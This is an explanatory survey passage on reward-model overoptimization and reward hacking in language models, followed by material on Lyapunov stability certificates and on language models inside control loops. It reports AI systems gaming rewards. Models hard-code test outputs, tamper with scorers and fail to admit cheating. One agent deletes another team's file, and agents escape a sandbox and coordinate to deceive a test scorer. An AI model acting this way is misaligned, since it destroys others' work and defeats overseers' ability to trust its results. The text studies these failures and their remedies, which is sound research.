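Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the policy.

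They used two optimization methods. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fits

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for PPO,

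where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For PPO, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline was weaker. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same divergence.

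Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

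The same pattern has also been found in some methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning got worse almost from the start. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers were on average 86 words longer than before and contained more citations and legal jargon.

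The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007. If this were the divergence over whole answers, accuracy could have moved at most 6 points from its starting value, so it is probably an average per token. An engineer who copies a KL limit from one system to another needs to know whether the limit applies per token or per whole answer.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong value everywhere but ranks all answers correctly, so using it for best-of-n selection cannot lower quality. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-workers in which quality can rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization makes more common.

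### How much gain the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from its starting point, given the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

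σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second term limits the gain according to the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A divergence of 10 permits a gain of up to 4.5σ, but only if pM is at least about 11,000. With less data, some of that divergence cannot improve quality.

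To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the best gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for that proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M, at least with noiseless labels.

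The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal proxy, which is each answer's expected true reward given all the comparisons. Every policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so quality may level off but cannot fall. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from the difference between this ideal proxy and a trained network's output.

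### Automatically checked rewards

An automatic check, such as a set of unit tests for a program, replaces the learned reward model. The reward then records exactly whether a program passes, but a program can pass without doing what was intended, for example by hard-coding the tests' expected outputs. The success rate in Suk and Duan's step-size theorem is the rate of passing, and it includes such programs.

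Suppose a model solves a hard programming task properly in 0.1% of attempts and hard-codes the outputs in 1%. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the pass rate rises from 1.1% toward 100%, but ten out of eleven passing programs are still hard-coded. Proper solutions rise from 0.1% to about 9% of attempts, so true quality never falls, even though the trained model cheats in about 91% of attempts. If the task were easier and the model solved it properly in 30% of attempts and hard-coded the outputs in 1%, only about 3% of passing programs would be hard-coded.

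Ordinary gradient steps can make the imbalance worse. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the score rises faster for the more common of two passing answers, because the model samples that answer more often.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking in similar terms, as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". A convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because such a solution can be a stationary point, or even the global optimum, of the reward the program actually computes.

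Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs agents on ordinary tasks and publishes the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models and listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

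Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker tests finished models, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from the rewards used in training.

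How often a model cheats depends on the task as well as the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This fits the programming example, where the share of hard-coded answers depends on how rarely the model finds a genuine solution.

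In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Like the controller with the movable offset, the agents could act on the measurement as well as the task.

### Reward models retrained during training

If a policy drifts toward answers that the reward model has never seen, developers can collect new comparisons on those answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by

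βd log k.

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each further retraining helps less. The formula can't hold for every k, because the gains would then grow without limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings diminishing gains.

A new reward model can also become unreliable quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy was trained to imitate an expert model's judgments and updated regularly during training. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps of each update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

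Retraining changes the objective, whereas the PPO convergence proofs assume a fixed reward. The effect is easy to see for exact gradient steps, which converge under a fixed reward between 0 and 1 because J cannot rise by more than 1 in total. Suppose instead that a new reward model arrives every N steps and lowers the current policy's score by at most δ. Each drop makes room for further increases, so with a learning rate η = 1/L the earlier argument gives only

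average squared gradient ≤ (2/η)(1/T + δ/N),

where T is the total number of steps. For N = 200 and δ = 0.2, the second term is as large as the first would be after 1,000 steps, and it does not shrink however long training continues.

A large δ may be a good sign, because a new reward model that catches more exploits lowers the score of a policy that relies on them. If the sum of the drops stays finite, the average gradient still goes to zero. The policy then settles at a stationary point of the final reward model, which is still a proxy.

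### What the remedies can prove

Limiting a policy's KL divergence from its starting model guarantees that it cannot become much worse. If true quality lies between 0 and 1 and the divergence over whole answers is at most K, quality can fall by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.02 the largest possible loss is 0.1, but for K = 2 it is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The same bound applies to gains, so a penalty strong enough to rule out serious harm also rules out most of the improvement.

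In practice, developers rely on the penalty at much larger divergences. Gao and colleagues found that it then worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In the three-answer example, λ = 0.04 works well and λ = 0.005 does harm, but nobody could tell which is which from the proxy scores alone.

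**Ensembles and pessimism.** Several reward models can score each answer, and training can use the lowest score. If that score never exceeds the answer's true quality, the policy's average score is a lower bound on its true quality. The policy has then provably improved once this bound is above the measured quality of the starting model.

The condition must hold for every answer the policy might find, including those no one has compared. Reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If three of them score the rare bad answer at 0.64, 0.66 and 0.70, the lowest score is still higher than the best answer's 0.62. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and co-workers that, for linear rewards, a pessimistic estimate succeeds where the ordinary one can fail, provided the data meet a coverage condition. They also cite Eisenstein and co-workers, who concluded that ensembles mitigate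 reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

**Better graders.** If a grader's error is at most ε on every answer, the policy with the highest score is within 2ε of the best possible quality. A small average error guarantees much less. In the three-answer example, the decline comes from one answer that the starting model produces 2% of the time. Lowering that answer's score from 0.64 to 0.60 would raise the quality of the fully optimized policy from 0.4 to 0.9. A more accurate score for the second answer would not change that policy unless the new score were above 0.64.

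*Chasing the Tail* (2025) draws the same lesson for language models, that performance depends on the grader's accuracy among the best answers, not on its average accuracy. The paper bases its rewards on rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Ordinary validation can miss the difference between the two kinds of accuracy. The 2026 survey cites work in which graders that reason before scoring beat graders that give only a verdict on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy was trained against the graders.

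More training prompts do not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues prove that, under a feature-coverage condition, a policy's shortfall on new prompts shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. They assume the true rewards are available and linear in known features. If a proxy replaces the true reward, the theorem could at most show that the policy will maximize the proxy on new prompts too.

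**Detection and hardened environments.** For automatically checked tasks, developers can look for cheating directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems in which agents could hard-code test cases or edit the test files. A language model acting as judge detected clear cases very well, and extra hidden tests added little. Developers can also close the loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, without reducing success on the tasks. These results cover only the shortcuts that each benchmark's designers knew how to recognize, so they do not limit how often a policy trained against the improved check will find a new one.

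## Stability certificates for a controller that is already trained

The theorems in earlier sections are meant to provide guarantees during learning. An engineer can instead train a controller by any method, freeze its weights, and prove that it keeps the system stable. This proof doesn't depend on how the weights were found, so it needs neither persistence of excitation nor an accurate critic. It does need a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, but this needn't be the value function, and a second network can learn it.

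### Counterexamples as training data

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a ReLU network V on sampled states, with a loss that penalizes violations of the conditions for a Lyapunov function. These conditions can fail between the samples even when the loss is low, so a separate program, the verifier, checks the whole region. If the verifier finds a state that violates the conditions, the training program adds that state to the data and continues. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

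*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier does this. The engineer supplies a box of states and a formula for the quantity to check, which contains V, the controller and the dynamics. The verifier first searches for a violation by following gradients. If it finds none, it encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and combines these lines into a guaranteed bound for the whole box. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, where the lines fit more tightly.

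Yarbrough and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece the slope of V is constant, so only the dynamics vary, and positivity needs to be checked only at the corners. The pieces can be checked in parallel, and each faulty piece yields its own counterexample. For one early candidate, this produced 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

Training on counterexamples works best as a finishing step. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them unless the controller and V already nearly worked. Random sampling is a poor way to reach that point because the states from which the controller succeeds can be rare. In the cart-and-pole example, they filled less than 1% of the training box. The first stage therefore samples from both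 inside and outside the estimated region of success, and enlarges the box as successful trajectories reach new states.

### A check by hand

Take the system ẋ = x + u again, with the trained controller u = −3 tanh x, whose force never exceeds 3. Let the candidate be V(x) = |x|, which a ReLU network with two hidden units can represent exactly. By symmetry we need to check only positive states, where V changes at the rate

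x − 3 tanh x.

Suppose the region extends to x = 2. On any interval from a to b, x is at most b and tanh x is at least tanh a, so the rate is at most b − 3 tanh a. For the whole interval from 0 to 2 this bound is 2, which proves nothing, so we split:

| Interval | Bound on the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.28 | Proved |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Split again |
| ½ to 1 | −0.39 | Proved |
| 0 to ½ | 0.5 | Split again |
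| ¼ to ½ | −0.23 | Proved |

Each split settles the upper half and leaves the lower half unproved, so the process never reaches zero. After 21 splits, the unproved states all lie within 10⁻⁶ of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a neighbourhood of this size, and other methods exclude larger ones. Such a check proves only that the state gets very close to the target. In this example, we can use calculus for the remaining states. Since tanh x is at least x − x³/3, the rate is at most −2x + x³, which is negative for x between 0 and 1.41.

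A check can fail because of V or because of the controller. Suppose V decreased as x increased from 1 to 1.5, with a slope of -0.2. At x = 1.2 the state moves toward the target at speed 1.30, so V would rise at a rate of 0.26. More training could fix V. But if the region extended to 4, the verifier would find states such as 3.5, from which x grows without limit. Beyond 2.98 the controller can't push hard enough to bring the state back, so no Lyapunov function would pass the check on that region. The engineer must improve the controller or choose a smaller region.

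### The region and the model

A box in which V always falls is not necessarily a box that the state never leaves. One of Yarbrough and colleagues' test systems is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

checked for both variables between −10 and 10. From the state (9, 9), x₁ rises to about 2,981 before it falls. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole box as certified, but the conditions they check prove convergence only from a level set of V that fits inside it. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues builds this into the check. It requires V to fall only where V is below a chosen level, and it separately requires that the state cannot leave the box from there.

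The verifier also needs a model, because the rate of change of V depends on f and g, and measurements give that rate only at the states visited. A model with a known error bound is enough to prove a weaker result. If the true velocity in the one-variable example could differ from the model by up to 0.2, V would still fall everywhere between about 0.1 and 2, so the state would settle within about 0.1 of the target.

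### How large a system can be certified

Yarbrough and colleagues certified the following systems without a graphics processor. The total time includes training V and all the failed checks.

| System | State variables | Controller network | Lyapunov network | Total time | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 11 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | None | 2 layers of 24 | 43 s | 11.7 s |
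| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 3 layers of 14 | 3,194 s | 143 s |
| Epidemic on a ten-node network | 10 | None | 3 layers of 8 | 77 s | About 3 s |

For the robot arm, two leading general-purpose verifiers failed to finish the final check within an hour. The arm's controller has about 13,000 weights. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller language models in the earlier experiments, has about 300,000 times as many, and a trillion-parameter model has about 77 million times as many.

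The number of state variables is often a tighter limit than the number of weights. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives a worst-case estimate of how many boxes a verifier must examine. For a box with sides of length 1, a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and a tolerance of 0.1, the estimate is proportional to

(10√n)ⁿ,

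where n is the number of state variables. This is 200 for two variables, 160,000 for four and 10¹⁵ for ten. Bounds that also use the function's curvature can reduce the last figure to 10¹⁰, if the curvature is at most 1. Real cases can be much easier, as the epidemic model shows, but Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but no known method can rule violations out efficiently in every case.

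Certificates for much larger systems rely on special structure or prove less. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) covers a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. It proves that the system avoids unsafe states but not that it settles, and it applies only to monotone systems, in which raising the starting state never lowers a later one. *SCORE* (2026) uses sampling to give a statistical guarantee for a system with 500 variables. That system is linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix would have shown directly whether it is stable. For systems with random noise, the examples in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) have at most five dimensions.

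### Building the certificate into learning

Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif (2019), in *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints*, restrict what an ADP actor may do while it learns. The designer supplies a model, a stabilizing controller, and a Lyapunov function V that falls at a rate of at least k(x) under that controller. The actor then looks for the action that the critic rates cheapest, subject to

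dV/dt ≤ −k(x) + γ,

where γ is a small positive number. The constraint doesn't involve the critic, so a bad critic can raise the cost but can't destabilize the system. Unlike the failed robustifying term, it also accounts for the direction in which V slopes.

V must fall wherever k(x) exceeds γ. Göhrt and colleagues conclude that the state converges to the set where k(x) ≤ γ. However, their argument guarantees convergence only to the smallest level set of V that contains that set, as with the residual ball of the 2010 actor-critic. In their two-variable test, both sets are the same disc, with a radius of 0.32. Their proof that the action always obeys the constraint treats the state as fixed, although the constraint changes as the state moves.

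The test covered 2,601 starting states, and the method achieved a lower value of the cost function than the supplied controller for a range of them. V = ½‖x‖² was a fortunate choice because it is the optimal value function for this problem, as substituting it into the HJB equation shows. The constraint therefore never excludes the optimal action, but it might with another Lyapunov function.

For polynomial systems, policy iteration itself can produce certificates. Jiang and Jiang (2014), in *Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, replace the evaluation equation with an inequality:

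−∇Vᵀ(f + gμ) − Q − μᵀRμ ≥ 0.

V must now fall at least as fast as the policy μ incurs cost, so V is both a Lyapunov function and an upper bound on the total cost. To prove the inequality, a program writes the left-hand side as a sum of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. Finding such a sum is a convex optimization problem, whereas checking directly whether a polynomial of degree four or more is ever negative is NP-hard.

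For ẋ = x + u with u = −3x and V = px², the left-hand side is (4p − 10)x². This is a square whenever p is at least 2.5, and p = 2.5 gives the exact cost. If the program stopped early at p = 2.6, V would still be a valid certificate, and the next gain, 2.6, would still stabilize the system. An approximate solution of the original evaluation equation does not guarantee either property.

Jiang and Jiang prove that every policy in the sequence stabilizes the system from every starting state. They assume polynomial dynamics, a smooth optimal value function, and a starting policy that already has a sum-of-squares certificate. A version that learns from data doesn't need the exact coefficients of the dynamics. The main limits are the number of state variables and the restriction to polynomials. A V with terms of degree two to four has 12 coefficients for two state variables, 990 for ten, and about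 4.6 million for a hundred. Some stable systems, including the one above whose state rises to 2,981, have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere.

A certificate can also apply to a model without applying to the real system. In *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025), one transformer predicts a system's next state and another supplies a Lyapunov function V. If the predicted state doesn't lower V enough, the program shrinks the prediction toward zero until it does. This guarantees that the predictions converge. Jena and colleagues assume that the real system is stable. If it weren't, the correction would make the predictions wrong.

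### A language model inside the loop

The simplest way to use a language model in control is to have it write the controller and then verify the result, since the proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey this use along with others in which the model keeps working while the machine runs. They recommend that a fast conventional controller operate the machine while the language model occasionally changes its settings, such as the target position. They treat the model's error in a setting as a disturbance d and apply a property called input-to-state stability:

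‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖d‖).

The first term, the effect of the starting state, fades to zero over time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far, and is zero if there has been none. For ẋ = x + u with u = −3x + d, the bound is

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)|x(0)| + ½ sup|d|.

If the language model misplaces the target by at most 0.1, the disturbance is at most 0.3 and the state ends up within 0.15 of the right place.

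With a real actuator, the disturbance must be small as well as bounded. Under u = −3 tanh x, a constant push of 1 moves the state from 0 to about 0.59, where it stays. A constant push of 1.4 makes the state grow without limit, because the controller's force exceeds the system's own outward push by at most 1.30.

A bounded error in a setting may not produce a bounded disturbance. Suppose the language model chooses the gain and picks 0.5 instead of 3. The error in the action is then 2.5x, where x is the state, so it grows with the state, and the closed loop is unstable. Du and Chan assume that the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the error in the setting. This is true for a target position, but it is true for a gain only if something else already keeps the state bounded.

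The limit on the model's error is the weakest part of the argument. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, but the stability bound depends on the largest error that ever occurs. If each call to the model independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 calls will exceed it. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem" and acknowledge that nobody can yet bound the error in general. They see conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calibrate a model's uncertainty, as the most direct route to a probabilistic bound. But this calibration assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and a controller's own mistakes can take the machine into unfamiliar states.

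Software can instead impose a hard limit on the error. If it rejects any target position outside the range from −1 to 1, the error can't exceed 2. The stability proof then holds if the controller tolerates errors of that size. It would also hold if the settings were random numbers, so the limit protects the machine but doesn't show that the language model is useful.

### Stability without a target state

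A language-model agent that writes software or answers email has no resting state, so its designers would need to define "stable" differently. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) associate stability with bounded, reliable outputs. Boundedness alone means little for text, because every token comes from a finite vocabulary and every answer has a maximum length.

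Contraction, which the 2026 tutorial also covers, requires any two trajectories of a system to approach each other, regardless of where they end up. For an agent, this could mean that a small change in the wording of a request should not lead to a very different outcome. The texts themselves can't converge if the context only grows, because an early difference stays in it. A verifier would need a definition of distance between outcomes and a model of how the agent's actions produce them.

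A more practical choice is invariance, in which the system never leaves a set of permitted states. Control engineers prove this with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. The condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α positive,

lets the state approach the boundary but not cross it. Du and Chan describe a counterpart for language-model agents, an external monitor that blocks any action that breaks a written rule. For example, a monitor could prevent a coding agent from changing files outside its own folder, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee needs no Lyapunov function and no analysis of the model's weights, but it covers only what the rule covers. If the tests are in the same folder, the agent can still rewrite them so that a faulty program passes.
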